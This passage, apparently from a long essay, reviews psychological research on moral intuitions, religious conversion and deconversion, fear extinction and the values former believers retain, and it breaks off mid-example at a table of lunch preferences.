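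Haidt's social intuitionist model has six links, four of which are illustrated by the following example. Suppose a woman hears about a family who ate their pet dog after a car killed it, a story Haidt has used in research. She feels disgust and immediately judges that the family did wrong (*intuitive judgement*). She then looks for reasons to support her judgement, perhaps that the meat was unsafe (*post hoc reasoning*). She gives her husband these reasons, and they sway him if they provoke a similar feeling in him (*reasoned persuasion*). Her friends may come to share her view merely because she holds it (*social persuasion*).

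Haidt thought the other two links operated less often. In *reasoned judgement*, the woman might use logic to overrule her first judgement, especially if her disgust was weak and she had time to think. In *private reflection*, she might imagine how the family felt about the dog, and a new feeling such as pity might compete with the disgust.

The first two links resemble the layered picture, with feeling underneath and justification on top. But through the links between people, a friend, a spouse or a congregation can change someone's intuitions at any age. Haidt also thought late childhood and adolescence were important in forming moral intuitions, and those acquired then are different from an infant's fears or needs. He cited research on Japanese children who had lived in America, which suggested that the years from about nine to 15 mattered most for absorbing a culture's way of feeling about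 relationships.

The most famous evidence for the model is moral dumbfounding, in which people stick to a moral judgement after running out of reasons for it. Haidt and two colleagues interviewed about 30 students at the University of Virginia in a study that circulated widely from 2000 but never appeared in a journal. In one story, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. Most students condemned them. When students mentioned birth defects or emotional damage, the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out. Many then admitted they could not explain their view but refused to give it up.

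Edward Royzman and colleagues argued in 2015 that these students did have reasons. Many people do not believe the story's assurance that no harm will follow, and hearing an interviewer repeat that assurance gives them no reason to stop worrying. Others think that breaking a rule against incest is wrong in itself. When Royzman's team set aside people with either kind of reason, they found almost nobody who was truly dumbfounded. The philosopher Peter Railton made a related point using the example of siblings who play Russian roulette and come to no harm. Their luck does not make the game acceptable, and someone who condemns it is responding to a real risk.

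Cillian McHugh and colleagues have since defended a weaker version of Haidt's claim. In their studies, some people admitted having no reason for their judgement, and those who cited harm as their reason often failed to apply the same principle to other cases. So dumbfounding probably occurs, though less often than the original interviews suggested.

Even a clear case would show only that a person cannot explain a judgement. Most English speakers cannot explain why "a big red ball" sounds right and "a red big ball" sounds wrong, but that inability is not evidence of a primitive fear.

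### Teenagers' choices and their explanations

In 2009, the sociologist Stephen Vaisey brought dual-process ideas to the study of culture using a national survey of American teenagers, who were 13 to 17 when it began. The survey asked how they would decide what to do if they were unsure what was right. They could choose to do what would make them happy, what would help them get ahead, what an adult they respected advised, or what God or scripture told them.

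The answers teenagers picked in Vaisey's survey predicted their behavior more than two years later, including whether they used marijuana or cheated at school, even after he accounted for other differences between them. These answers were among his better predictors. Yet when interviewers asked some of the same teenagers to explain how they told right from wrong, most had little to say, and those who had picked different answers often gave similar explanations. Vaisey compared the survey to a police lineup and the interview to a session with a sketch artist, because a witness can often recognize a face they could not describe.

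The result shows that inarticulate people can still have moral outlooks that matter. It is weaker evidence on whether explicit ideologies grow out of early visceral motives. Picking "what God or scripture tells you" from a list is a conscious, verbal answer that comes close to stating an ideology. The answer may also be a good summary of how a teenager's parents and church have taught them to behave. Because the survey began in adolescence, it cannot show whether the outlook grew from an earlier fear or need.

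### Automatic does not mean early

Haidt and Vaisey both contrast a quick process with a verbal one, but the quick process is not necessarily learned early in life. Kihlstrom (2019), in *The motivational unconscious*, lists the features that psychologists traditionally use to identify an automatic process: a cue sets it off unavoidably, it runs to completion once started, it takes little effort, and it does not interfere with other mental activity. A response can have all of these features whether a person learned it at age two or at 42.

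Kihlstrom notes that processes typically become automatic through repeated practice, and reading is a clear example. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in. They slow down when the word "green" appears in red ink because they cannot help reading it. Psychologists treat this as a standard case of automatic processing, yet few people can read before the age of five. Similarly, chess masters see good moves at a glance after years of study, and drivers learn to brake before thinking about it.

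Responses that express deliberate motives and values can also become automatic. Kihlstrom describes a proposal by Jack Glaser and colleagues that people who deliberately resist their own prejudice can, with enough practice, come to resist it automatically, though the prejudice may survive alongside the new habit. Ayelet Fishbach and colleagues suggest that, similarly, seeing a cake may be enough to bring a practised dieter's diet to mind. In both cases the quick response began as a considered conviction, and someone who measured only how fast it occurred would mistake it for an early motive.

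Researchers may also be too ready to call a response automatic. Kihlstrom complains that many do so merely because nobody told participants to make it. In 2018 David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued that the features traditionally attributed to automatic processes often do not occur together, so there may be many more than two kinds of process. Their criticism carries extra weight because Bargh had been a leading advocate of automatic motives. If they are right, "fast" and "slow" are poor names for two layers of the mind, and even worse names for two stages of life.

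To support the view that explicit values build on early visceral motives, a dual-process study also needs evidence about childhood. In 2003, Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides asked students how wrong they thought brother-sister incest was and how long they had lived with opposite-sex siblings while growing up. Those who had lived with one longer condemned incest more strongly, even if the sibling was adopted or a step-sibling. This connects a moral judgement to a childhood experience that people don't give as a reason for it. But the finding is a single correlation based on students' recollections, and disgust at incest may be an unusual case, since a belief in free markets or the Trinity is much further from anything a small child feels.

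Sometimes the conviction may come before the feeling. Paul Rozin and colleagues reported in 1997 that people who had given up meat for moral reasons found it more disgusting than did people who had given it up for their health. Selection could explain this if squeamish people are drawn to moral arguments against meat. But many vegetarians say that they used to enjoy steak, accepted an argument against eating it, and only later developed a visceral, automatic disgust at the smell.

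## Conversion: who changes conviction and what changes with it

The disgust that some vegetarians develop for meat suggests that a new conviction can change a feeling. In conversion, a deep change of religious or moral conviction, the opposite may happen, with the feeling staying the same and leading the person to a new conviction. Marta may have joined her movement because she needed something dependable, still needed it when she left, and then found a philosophy of promising that met the need just as well. Converts are useful for testing this idea because their explicit ideology changes within a few years, or even an afternoon, and researchers can check what else changes with it. Studies that follow people through conversion find little change in basic temperament. They also find less evidence that an early need led to the conversion than studies that ask converts to remember their childhoods.

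### Sudden and gradual conversion

In *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902), the philosopher and psychologist William James described converts as people with a divided self who feel wrong, inferior and unhappy until conversion makes them feel whole, right and happy. According to *Spiritual Conversion* (Zinnbauer and Pargament, 1998), James thought conversion happened when religious ideas moved from the edge of a person's mind to its centre.

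James allowed that conversion could be gradual, but many early psychologists had in mind something like the apostle Paul's experience on the road to Damascus. Granqvist (2003), in *Attachment Theory and Religious Conversions*, calls this the classic view, in which conversion comes in a time of distress, is sudden and intense, and transforms the self. Later researchers described converts as people who look for a new way of life, try it out and gradually choose it. Rambo (1989) adds that conversion has many interacting causes, so no single explanation fits every convert.

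Zinnbauer and Pargament studied 130 Christian students who had converted, had gradually become more religious, or had not changed. The first two groups both differed from the unchanged students in what they reported about their lives before and after, but not much from each other. This counts against any theory in which sudden and gradual conversions have different causes, though one modest sample of students isn't enough to refute it.

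Deconversion is the loss of a faith. *Losing one's religion* treats it as the extreme case, in which someone renounces the faith and gives up the affiliation and identity that went with it. Large surveys usually use a cruder measure, a change in the religion people say they belong to. This measure counts someone who reports a new religion after marrying a churchgoer as a convert, along with someone who converted after seeing a vision. If early needs drive only the dramatic conversions, such surveys will understate the influence of those needs.

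### Childhood attachment and conversion

Lee Kirkpatrick and Phillip Shaver proposed in 1990 that childhood attachment to caregivers might explain who converts. Their compensation hypothesis is that people with unreliable caregivers turn to God as a substitute, often suddenly and in a crisis. Their correspondence hypothesis is that people expect God to treat them as their caregivers did. In a later version of this second hypothesis, secure children also tend to adopt their parents' outlook gradually, because they trust the people teaching it. A secure child of atheists should therefore usually become an atheist.

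In their original form, the two hypotheses could together explain almost any result. Davis and Granqvist (2026), in *Attachment, Religion, and Spirituality*, point out that a devout person with a bad childhood supported one hypothesis and a devout person with a good childhood supported the other. Kirkpatrick and Shaver found evidence for both in the same data. A riskier prediction is that sudden converts had less secure childhoods than gradual converts.

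*Religious conversion and perceived childhood attachment* (Granqvist and Kirkpatrick, 2004) pooled 11 questionnaire studies with 1,465 people. On average, sudden converts reported less secure childhoods and gradual converts more secure ones. The effects were small to medium, which conventionally means correlations of about .1 to .3, accounting for about 1% to 9% of the differences between people.

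In *The Transformed Self* (1989), the psychologist Chana Ullman argues from interviews that the typical convert becomes attached to a person or group more than to a doctrine. The attachment may be to a rabbi or guru, a group of welcoming friends, or a God who seems as real as another person. Ullman had earlier compared 40 converts to Judaism, Catholicism, the Baha'i faith and Hare Krishna with 30 people who had not converted. The converts remembered unhappier childhoods, particularly more trouble with their fathers, and four-fifths recalled serious distress in the two years before they converted.

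One of Ullman's examples is Ruth Ben-David Blau, who grew up in France with a Catholic mother she adored and an atheist father she described as a tyrant. She fought in the Resistance, converted to Judaism in 1951 and eventually joined one of the strictest sects in Jerusalem. She later smuggled a young boy out of Israel to keep his increasingly secular parents from raising him. Ullman notes that Blau distorts facts in her autobiography to fit her new outlook and leaves the conversion itself unexplained. Her description of her father may therefore be poor evidence that she converted in search of a better one, since by the time the book came out in 1979 she could have come to see a man who was merely difficult in the 1930s as a tyrant.

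All 11 studies in the meta-analysis relied on people's memories of how their parents had treated them, which is a weakness because conversion may change those memories. A religion may teach its converts to tell their lives as a story of rescue, which requires a hardship to be rescued from. Some converts will also have quarrelled with their parents over the conversion, and may therefore remember the whole relationship less kindly.

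There is some evidence that converts remember changing more than they did. In *In Search of the Psychological Antecedents and Consequences of Christian Conversion*, Hui, Cheung and colleagues describe a 2011 study in which converts and people close to them recalled large improvements in the converts' personalities, such as greater emotional stability and conscientiousness. When Hui and colleagues measured a different group before and after conversion, the converts' personalities had changed no more than other people's.

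Researchers can avoid this problem by asking about parents first and waiting to see who converts. *Attachment Predicts Adolescent Conversions at Young Life Religious Summer Camps* (2012) reports two studies of American teenagers, and only the second used this method. In the first, 162 teenagers gave accounts of their faith, and the results supported both hypotheses. In the second, 240 teenagers described their attachment to their parents before going to camp. Afterwards, 138 reported a gradual conversion and 21 a sudden one. Secure teenagers were more likely to report a gradual conversion, but insecure teenagers were no more likely to report a sudden one.

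The evidence for compensation disappeared when researchers measured attachment in advance. However, with 21 sudden converts, they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about two-thirds of a standard deviation, and the meta-analysis suggests the real difference is smaller. Another study that measured attachment first, cited by Hui and colleagues, found that anxiously attached women were more likely than other women to convert over the next four years, but did not find the same for men.

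Even if insecure people do convert to find a substitute parent, it is unclear whether a relationship with God makes them more secure over time. Cherniak, Mikulincer and colleagues (2021) report in *Attachment theory and religion* that no systematic study has tested this.

Greenwald, Mikulincer and colleagues (2021), in *Apostasy and Conversion*, studied 280 Israeli Jews who had either become religious or left religion. In both groups, people with more attachment anxiety described their change as more sudden and reported more rejection of their parents' level of religion and more emotional compensation. Anxious people may therefore meet the same need by leaving their parents' faith or by finding one their parents lacked. This is the best evidence in attachment research that one need can lead people to opposite doctrines.

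But everyone in the Israeli sample had changed religion, so the study cannot show that anxious people change more often. It shows only how they describe the change, and someone who worries a lot about relationships may describe any upheaval in emotional terms. The people who talked most about compensation also had lower well-being at the time of the study, so if they had been looking for comfort, many had not found enough. Other researchers, cited in the magazine The Psychologist, warn against treating loss of faith as conversion in reverse, because losing faith relieves anxiety for some people but not for others.

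### Distress and belief before a change of religion

Hui and colleagues surveyed Chinese adults in Hong Kong and Macau, mostly young, over three years. Of 455 who were not Christians at the start, 46 were Christians at the end. The belief that there is only one true religion predicted conversion. The odds of converting were 19 times higher for people who held that belief, though with so few converts the true figure could easily be 7 or 50. The future converts had not differed noticeably from the others in personality, values or recent life events, and having religious friends did not predict conversion.

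Someone who already thinks that one religion must be right only has to decide which one. Beliefs also predicted deconversion in *Characteristics, Predictors and Outcomes of Religious Deconversion*, which includes 502 people whom researchers followed in Germany and the United States. Those who put little trust in their religion's texts and teachings were much more likely to have left it about eight years later. This is partly true by definition, because a doubter has already begun to leave. Still, in both studies an idea best distinguished the people who would change.

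One result from Hong Kong hints that need may play a part in conversion. Future converts were more anxious at the start than matched non-believers, by about 0.38 standard deviations, although a joint test of anxiety, stress and depression found no difference. With 46 converts and 92 other people, the study would miss a gap of that size nearly half the time. Hui and colleagues conclude that anyone can become a Christian, whether "neurotic or poised", but their study was too small to support that.

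In *Religious switching and mental disorders in young adulthood*, Reini, Kolk and Saarela (2025) used Finnish registers, which do not depend on memory, to follow 1.06 million people from the age of 18 and see who took long sick leave for a mental disorder. Among people who changed religion, such leave became more common in the years before the change and remained common afterwards. Compared with Lutherans who stayed in the state church, those who left for no religion had a 54% higher rate of sick leave. Those who had no religion and joined the church had a 53% higher rate.

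Leaving is more clearly linked to distress than joining is, although these figures seem to show equal distress in both directions. The comparison with Lutherans is misleading for people who joined, because Finns who had no religion and never changed already had a rate 44% above that of the Lutherans. The joiners' rate was only about 6% higher than that of this group, a difference that could easily be chance. When Reini and colleagues compared brothers and sisters, those who left the church still had a 40% higher rate than those who stayed, so whatever siblings share, including much of their upbringing, explains only part of the link between leaving and distress.

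Trouble in adulthood is also different from an unmet need in childhood. Davis and Granqvist cite Anne Frank, whom they judge from her diary and other records to have been a securely attached child. She was not particularly religious until her family went into hiding from the Nazis, and her faith deepened over the next two years. A diary is weak evidence of attachment style, but the danger she faced is enough to explain why she prayed.

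### What changes and what stays the same

In *Religious Conversion and Personality Change*, Paloutzian, Richardson and Rambo (1999) concluded that conversion hardly changes basic traits and temperament but can profoundly change a person's goals, attitudes, behavior, identity and sense of meaning. Most of the research they reviewed relied on memory or a single survey, but three later studies measured people before and after conversion.

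The largest study, *Psychological change before and after religious conversion and deconversion* (Bleidorn, Lenhausen and colleagues, 2024), used 11 rounds of a survey of about 20,000 Dutch adults. The second, the Hong Kong study, compared its 46 converts with 92 people who were Christians throughout and 92 who never were. The third, *Longitudinal Study of Religious and Spiritual Transformation in Adolescents* (Schnitker, Barrett and Emmons, 2014), tested teenagers before a summer camp and a year later. One in three campers reported a religious transformation at the camp.

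| Study | Converts | Personality traits | Values, beliefs and practices | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleidorn and colleagues | 181 | Small falls in emotional stability, extraversion and agreeableness | More prayer and churchgoing before conversion, but no more belief in God | No change |
| Hui and colleagues | 46 | No more change than in other people | Tradition and benevolence rose, achievement and conformity fell | Anxiety and stress fell more than in other people |
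| Schnitker and colleagues | A third of campers | Not a main outcome | Gains in "moral sociability", such as patience and gratitude | Improved |

The claim about temperament holds up well. Dutch converts became slightly less emotionally stable, the opposite of what James's account would predict. In *Religion and the Development of Character*, Stronge, Bulbulia and colleagues (2020) also tracked New Zealanders' personalities before and after conversion and deconversion. A blog post on the religion website Patheos about neuroticism among that study's converts suggests that joining a religion in a largely secular country may isolate people. This is a guess, but it would also fit the Netherlands.

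The evidence that goals and values change is weaker. In Hong Kong, converts' values mostly moved towards those of established Christians, and five of the ten values changed differently in the three groups, too many to attribute to chance. But the measure of tradition was unreliable, because answers to its questions barely correlated with each other. Conformity fell, which is hard to explain if converts are looking for rules to follow. Hui and colleagues suggest that becoming a Christian in a secular society takes some willingness to stand out.

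The improvements in well-being are also open to doubt. The Hong Kong converts started out more anxious than the non-believers, and people who are unusually anxious in one survey tend to be closer to average in the next, whether or not they convert. The teenagers who reported a transformation at camp may have been maturing faster than the others anyway. In the much larger Dutch sample, converts' average happiness did not change. If most of them had converted to relieve a painful need, it should have risen somewhat, although a few desperate people could have benefited without noticeably changing the average if many others joined for the sake of a spouse.

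The Dutch converts began to attend church and pray more before they converted, but their belief in God did not grow. This looks more like settling into a community than discovering a truth or a heavenly parent, and it fits the later view of conversion better than the classic one.

Stable temperament after a conversion could support the layered picture or count against it. The convert may have carried an old need into a new creed, or the creed may never have depended on temperament, in which case there was no reason for one to change with the other. To find out which, researchers would have to measure the particular need that the old creed was supposed to meet, since more precise measures of broad traits will not settle the question.

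### Meat and moral argument

People can also convert to a moral cause without joining a religion. The psychologist Paul Rozin calls it moralisation when a preference, such as a taste for vegetables, becomes a value. In research published in 2019, Matthew Feinberg and colleagues followed people through three experiments and courses about the suffering of farm animals, questioning them repeatedly to see who came to regard eating meat as a moral issue.

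Feinberg's team identified two main routes to a moral conviction about eating meat. Some people felt guilt or disgust when they thought about meat. Others connected meat to a principle they already held, which the team calls moral piggybacking. Someone who has always opposed cruelty, for instance, may turn against meat once they accept that factory farming is cruel. The emotional route could involve an early visceral motive, but the second starts from an existing conviction and does not require an unmet need.

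In 2020, Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer tested whether teaching changes behavior. They assigned 1,332 university students to discuss an article on either charitable giving or the ethics of eating meat, with an optional video. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. In campus receipts, the share of the meat group's larger purchases that included meat fell from 52% to 45%, while the charity group's stayed at 52%.

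A class changed some students' convictions and even their lunch choices. Because the students were assigned to two groups, childhood cannot easily explain the difference between the groups. The researchers could not tell whether the article, the discussion or the video was responsible, and the video may have worked by arousing pity. Temperament may also have influenced which students changed their minds, which would be a selection effect.

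A visceral motive can also hold back a moral conversion. In a 2010 experiment by Steve Loughnan, Nick Haslam and Brock Bastian, people who had just eaten dried beef thought cows deserved less moral concern than people who had just eaten nuts did. The study was small, and many similar effects reported in that period turned out to be unreliable. If the finding is right, an appetite can shape a moral opinion immediately, without any influence from childhood.

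### Moving between opposed movements

In *The True Believer* (1951), the writer Eric Hoffer argued that the same need can draw people to many different doctrines. He thought mass movements compete for the same frustrated people, so a fanatical communist would find it easier to become a fascist or a Catholic than to become a moderate liberal.

Some lives fit this closely. Horst Mahler helped to found the Red Army Faction, a left-wing terrorist group in West Germany, in 1970. Thirty years later he joined the far-right National Democratic Party, and he afterwards went to prison for denying the Holocaust. The novelist Arthur Koestler, a former communist, explained his own conversion much as Hoffer would have, saying that he was ripe for it and lived in a society thirsty for faith.

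But people remember cases like Mahler's because they are strange. Koestler's account appeared in *The God That Failed* (1949), in which six writers who had joined or admired communism explained why they gave it up. None of them had become a fascist, though the editor, a Labour politician, was unlikely to have invited one who had. Jürgen Falter's research on Weimar elections also counts against Hoffer. The Nazis gained most of their new votes from people who had not voted before and from supporters of liberal and conservative parties, and comparatively few from Communists. But Hoffer was writing mainly about militants, who are more committed than voters.

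Opposed movements may attract similar people. In a 2020 study of more than 700 Americans, Leor Zmigrod and colleagues found that strong supporters of either party did worse than moderates on tasks that required them to adapt to changing rules. This suggests that rigid thinking goes with strong partisanship on both sides. The study does not show that the rigidity came first, and being slow to notice a new rule is very different from visceral motives such as fear or the need for a caregiver.

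To test Hoffer's claim, researchers would first have to know how often people who leave one strict movement join another. Suppose that over ten years 8% of former members do so, compared with 1% of similar people who never belonged to one. That difference would be striking, but it could arise partly because former members have fewer friends outside such movements and more experience of living in one. Blau's experience in the Resistance, her first cause, was part of the reason a leader of her sect, her second, asked her to hide the boy. Opposed movements can also share ideas. Both of Mahler's were hostile to the United States and to liberal capitalism.

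Researchers would get better evidence by measuring people's needs before they join any movement, preferably in childhood. If converts bring the same need to a new doctrine, the neediest people should choose strict movements whatever those movements teach, even after researchers account for friends and shared ideas. Their need should ease while they belong, grow when they leave, and ease again when they find a replacement. Former members who instead marry someone dependable should be less likely to join a second movement. If they are just as likely to join, the need probably did not draw them in.

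Marta would be a doubtful case even then. Her movement gave her companions, a timetable and people who told her what to do. A theory of promising is strict, but it provides none of these. If she still needed a substitute for a parent at 40, another movement would have served her better than a philosophy.

Finland's registers could support a rough version of the test. Each year they record people's membership in about fifty denominations, their family situation, and their sick leave for mental disorders. Researchers could check whether people who leave a strict denomination during a crisis are especially likely to join another strict one, and whether those who marry in the meantime are less likely to. Sick leave is a crude measure of a need, but it doesn't rely on people's memories of their fathers.

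## What remains of earlier learning, and when a motive outgrows its origin

People who leave a religion and take up new convictions may not have lost the old ones. Psychologists have two opposed accounts of what happens to early learning. In the first, new learning covers the old without erasing it, so a fear can return long after it seems to have gone. In the second, something a person first wanted as a means becomes an end, so a conviction can outlast the need that produced it. Experiments on fear support the first account well, at least over days and weeks. The second is much harder to show, because a hidden reward may still sustain a motive that seems independent.

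### How an extinguished fear comes back

In a typical experiment on human fear, people get a mild electric shock after seeing a blue square but not after a yellow one, and they soon start to sweat or flinch when they see the blue one. The experimenter then shows the blue square many times without a shock until the reaction fades. Psychologists call this extinction, and therapists use something similar when they treat a spider phobia by gradually exposing the patient to spiders.

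The obvious explanation is that people unlearn the fear. The best-known mathematical model of conditioning, the Rescorla-Wagner model, has this consequence. In a simple form it is

$$V_{n+1} = V_n + \alpha(\lambda - V_n)$$

where $V_n$ is the strength of the link between square and shock after $n$ presentations, $\alpha$ is the speed of learning, and $\lambda$ is 1 if a shock follows and 0 if it does not. With $\alpha = 0.3$, ten squares without a shock reduce $V$ from 1 to about 0.03. The equation keeps no record that $V$ was ever higher, so the fear should stay away.

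According to *The computational nature of memory modification*, psychologists now widely agree that extinction does not erase a learned fear, because the fear can return in three ways. In *renewal*, it returns in a new setting. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* describes the standard experiment, in which rats learn to fear a signal in one box, lose the fear in a box with a different floor and smell, and fear the signal again when they go back to the first box. In *spontaneous recovery*, the fear returns simply because time has passed. In *reinstatement*, a new shock without the signal is enough to revive the fear of the signal.

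Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, concludes from many such experiments that, in general, what an animal learns second depends more on the setting than what it learned first does. An extinguished response can return even in a third box, where the animal has neither learned nor lost it. "Setting" may also include the time, a drug or a state of stress. Marta is therefore in a different setting when she is waiting for her biopsy result than when she is at her desk, which might be why her old movement's prayers come back to her.

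However, the rule concerns the order of learning, not age. The "early" learning in these experiments is usually only days or weeks old, so the rule applies equally to a childhood fear and to a fear someone acquired at 30 and lost at 32.

Evidence from people is also mixed. Anderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 242 studies in *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* and tentatively concluded that fear returns most strongly about a day after extinction, and less strongly after a few weeks. In one recent experiment, *The impact of distal stress on the spontaneous recovery*, people again rated the signal as more frightening, expected a shock and startled more easily, but they did not sweat more. Their fear was no stronger after two weeks than after one day. Very few researchers have waited longer than a month before testing. One team waited a year, but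 it tested only 16 people and found no sign of the fear even on the first day.

There may also be ways to weaken a fear permanently. In *A novelty-retrieval-extinction paradigm leads to persistent attenuation of remote fear memories*, researchers let nine mice explore an unfamiliar arena, then reminded them of the frightening signal and extinguished the fear. The fear did not return in any of the three ways. Results in people conflict. Anderson and colleagues describe a study of 219 people in which a reminder ten minutes before extinction helped keep fear away for up to three months. But Chalkia and colleagues found no lasting benefit when they repeated an earlier experiment of this kind in 2020, using a plan they had registered in advance.

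### Two attitudes to the same thing

Timothy Wilson, Samuel Lindsey and Tonya Schooler proposed in 2000 that attitudes can work in much the same way. In their theory of dual attitudes, a new attitude may override an old one without replacing it. For example, a man might grow up in a family that despises foreigners and later sincerely reject that view. His old attitude would still be activated automatically, while the new one would take some effort and motivation to retrieve. The old one should therefore show when he is rushed, or in behavior he doesn't think to control, such as how far he sits from a foreigner. He need not feel torn, because he is usually aware only of the new attitude.

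Wilson and his colleagues thought the automatic attitude would change slowly, like an old habit. An experiment published in 2006 by Aiden Gregg, Beate Seibt and Mahzarin Banaji fits this. They taught people that one imaginary tribe was kind and another cruel, then told them that the two had been mixed up. People readily reversed what they said about the tribes, but their automatic preferences, inferred from how quickly they sorted words, changed much less.

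Later work shows that automatic attitudes can change, and that the change sometimes lasts. Thomas Mann and Melissa Ferguson (2015) told people about a man who broke into his neighbours' houses and took precious things. People formed a bad automatic impression of him, then learned that the houses were on fire and the precious things were children. Their automatic impression reversed, and the new one was still there three days later. The new fact seems to have worked because it changed the meaning of the old ones. Merely countering an old attitude does less. In 2016 Calvin Lai and colleagues tested nine ways of reducing automatic racial preferences in over 6,000 students. All nine worked at first, but none still worked after a few hours or days.

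Tessa Charlesworth and Banaji found that Americans' automatic preference for straight over gay people fell by about a third between 2007 and 2016. Their millions of tests came from different volunteers each year, so they could not track changes in individuals. But the preference also fell among older people, so generational change alone is unlikely to explain the decline. The dual-attitudes theory is probably right that an old reaction can outlast the opinion that went with it, but too pessimistic if it implies that the reaction is permanent.

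### What former believers keep

Psychologists can look for traces of earlier learning outside the laboratory by comparing people who have left a religion with people who never had one. Van Tongeren, DeWall and colleagues (2021), in *Religious residue*, did this with 3,071 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong. On several measures, including how helpful people said they were, current believers scored highest, people who had never been religious scored lowest, and former believers scored in between.

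Their next study gave 1,626 people from the same countries a chance to donate part of their payment to Save the Children, or to spend between 5 and 15 extra minutes on another survey. Former believers gave less money than believers but more than people who had never been religious. Among those who volunteered time, current believers offered more minutes than both other groups, and former believers did not stand out as they had with money. Young (2020), in *People who have lost their religion show “residues” of religious past*, points out that the researchers asked everyone about religion first, which may have made believers and former believers more generous.

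Some values seem to stay longer than others. In *The values of religious nones, dones, and sacralized Americans*, Schwadel, Hardy and colleagues (2021) used a survey that followed young Americans from adolescence into their twenties. Those who had left a religion were closer to believers on the conservation values of security, conformity and tradition than those who had never belonged to one were. But *‘Residue effect’* (Gayman, 2021) reports that they cared more than the never religious about self-direction, hedonism and achievement. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that people may especially enjoy freedoms their religion used to restrict. The conservation values lasted best in former evangelicals.

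*Religious Identity and Morality* (2021) found the same pattern in moral concerns such as loyalty, authority and purity. Believers cared about them most, former believers less, and people who had never been religious least. Two of the researchers add in an article for The Conversation that former believers come to resemble people who were never religious over time.

Fear of hell is much closer to a visceral motive than respect for tradition is. *To Hell With the Devil* (Van Tongeren, Brady and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 925 people and found that former believers gave more credence to hell and the devil than the never religious did, though the difference was small. Some of these former believers no longer believed in God. *Can't Escape Hell* (Casper, Swanson and colleagues, 2023) reports average scores for such beliefs of 3.42 among believers, 2.07 among former believers and 1.87 among the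 never religious.

One way to judge these figures is to ask how much of the gap between believers and the never religious former believers have kept:

$$k = \frac{F - N}{R - N}$$

Here $R$, $F$ and $N$ are the average scores of religious, formerly religious and never religious people. If $k$ is 1, formerly religious people score the same on average as religious people, and if it is 0, they score the same as never religious people. For hell and the devil, $k$ is about 0.13.

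The same calculation works for a Belgian study, *Personality and values of deconverts* (Saroglou, Karim and Day, 2020), which compared believers with a religious upbringing, nonbelievers with a religious upbringing, and nonbelievers without one.

| Measure | Religious | Formerly religious | Never religious | Share kept ($k$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in hell, the devil and the like (Casper) | 3.42 | 2.07 | 1.87 | 13% |
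| Tradition (Saroglou) | 3.66 | 2.36 | 2.25 | 8% |
| Conformity (Saroglou) | 3.50 | 3.05 | 2.94 | 20% |
| Importance of spirituality (Saroglou) | 5.77 | 4.10 | 3.50 | 26% |

The small Belgian differences in tradition and conformity between former believers and the never religious could easily be due to chance. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, both values depended on whether people currently believed, not on how their parents had raised them. Only spirituality depended on both. The sample was mostly women and was recruited starting with one researcher's acquaintances, so the exact shares matter less than the contrast with Schwadel's results.

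The two studies may disagree because they define leaving religion differently. Saroglou studied people who had stopped believing in God, while Schwadel studied people who had stopped identifying with a religion. Pew Research Center (2024) reports that most Americans without a religion still believe in God or another higher power. *New research shows God-believing ‘nones’ align closely with religious Americans* (Gayman, 2026) describes a study in which unaffiliated people who believed in God were far more likely than other unaffiliated people to share the policy preferences of the affiliated. If someone stops calling herself a Baptist but still believes in God, we may need no special explanation for why she keeps her Baptist values.

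Former believers' politics seem to show no residue of their religion. *Religious Dones Become More Politically Liberal After Leaving Religion* (2025) pooled several samples and found former believers more liberal than both believers and people who had never been religious. PsyPost's *Study finds a shift toward liberal politics after leaving religion* reports that in a sample of young people whom researchers followed over time, former believers were about as liberal as the never religious, however long ago they had left. *Morality, Spirituality, and Residual Religion* (2026), a survey of 1,304 Americans, also found no residue in values such as family loyalty and deference. Only 20% of the former believers in that survey said they had ever been deeply committed, so many of them had little commitment that could have left a residue.

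Religious residue, where it is real, comes mostly from teaching. A child learns from parents and clergy to respect tradition, and the adult goes on respecting it even after adopting a different outlook. This shows that one explicit outlook can persist beneath another, but it doesn't show that an infant's fear or need lies beneath both.

### Whether leavers were always different

Former believers might also fall between the other two groups because they were never typical believers. If the people who leave a church are mainly those who cared least for tradition as members, they will score below the people who stay, and their scores need not reflect any lasting effect of their former religion.

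Hui, Cheung and colleagues (2018), in *Psychological changes during faith exit*, checked this by surveying 632 Chinese Protestants, 188 of whom gave up their faith within three years. While they were still Christians, these 188 had beliefs and values more like those of nonbelievers in other studies than like those of believers. After they left, their values changed much as Christians' values did, except that they came to care more about stimulation.

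German and American research on deconversion supports the same conclusion. *Characteristics, Predictors and Outcomes of Religious Deconversion* found that people who left their religion scored lower on every measure of religiousness both about eight years before they reported leaving and eight years after. An earlier abstract of the study also suggests that a drift towards religious indifference outweighs any signs of religious residue.

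These studies do not rule out residue. People may begin to lose their faith years before they stop going to church, so the "before" measurement may have come too late. The fading Schwadel's team reports is evidence for residue, since a fixed difference between people shouldn't fade. But in a sample of people in their twenties, those who left longest ago also left youngest, and someone who stopped believing at 14 had less time to absorb anything, which could also explain the fading. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare people who had been equally devout for equally long and then left at different times.

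Schwadel's team also found that people who had grown up without a religion and later joined one valued security even more than lifelong members did. Schwadel says the new religion may have taught them to value security, or people who already valued it may have sought out a religion, which would be a selection effect.

### Masha's lunch

Researchers use surveys to look for traces of earlier learning in what people believe, value or feel. The philosopher Sara Aronowitz suggests that traces may also remain in how people organize their everyday thinking. She imagines Masha, an atheist who grew up in an observant Jewish home. Masha sincerely thinks the religious law doesn't matter and feels no guilt about breaking it. Yet when she plans her week, she separates the Sabbath from the other days, and she counts a day from sunset. When she thinks about lunch, she asks herself whether to have meat or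 dairy.

The question can affect what she eats even if she no longer cares about the rule behind it. Suppose, to add some numbers to the example, that Masha would enjoy four possible lunches this much out of ten:

| | Spicy | Mild |
|---|---|---|
| **Meat** | 9 | 3 |
| **Dairy** | 6 | 7 |

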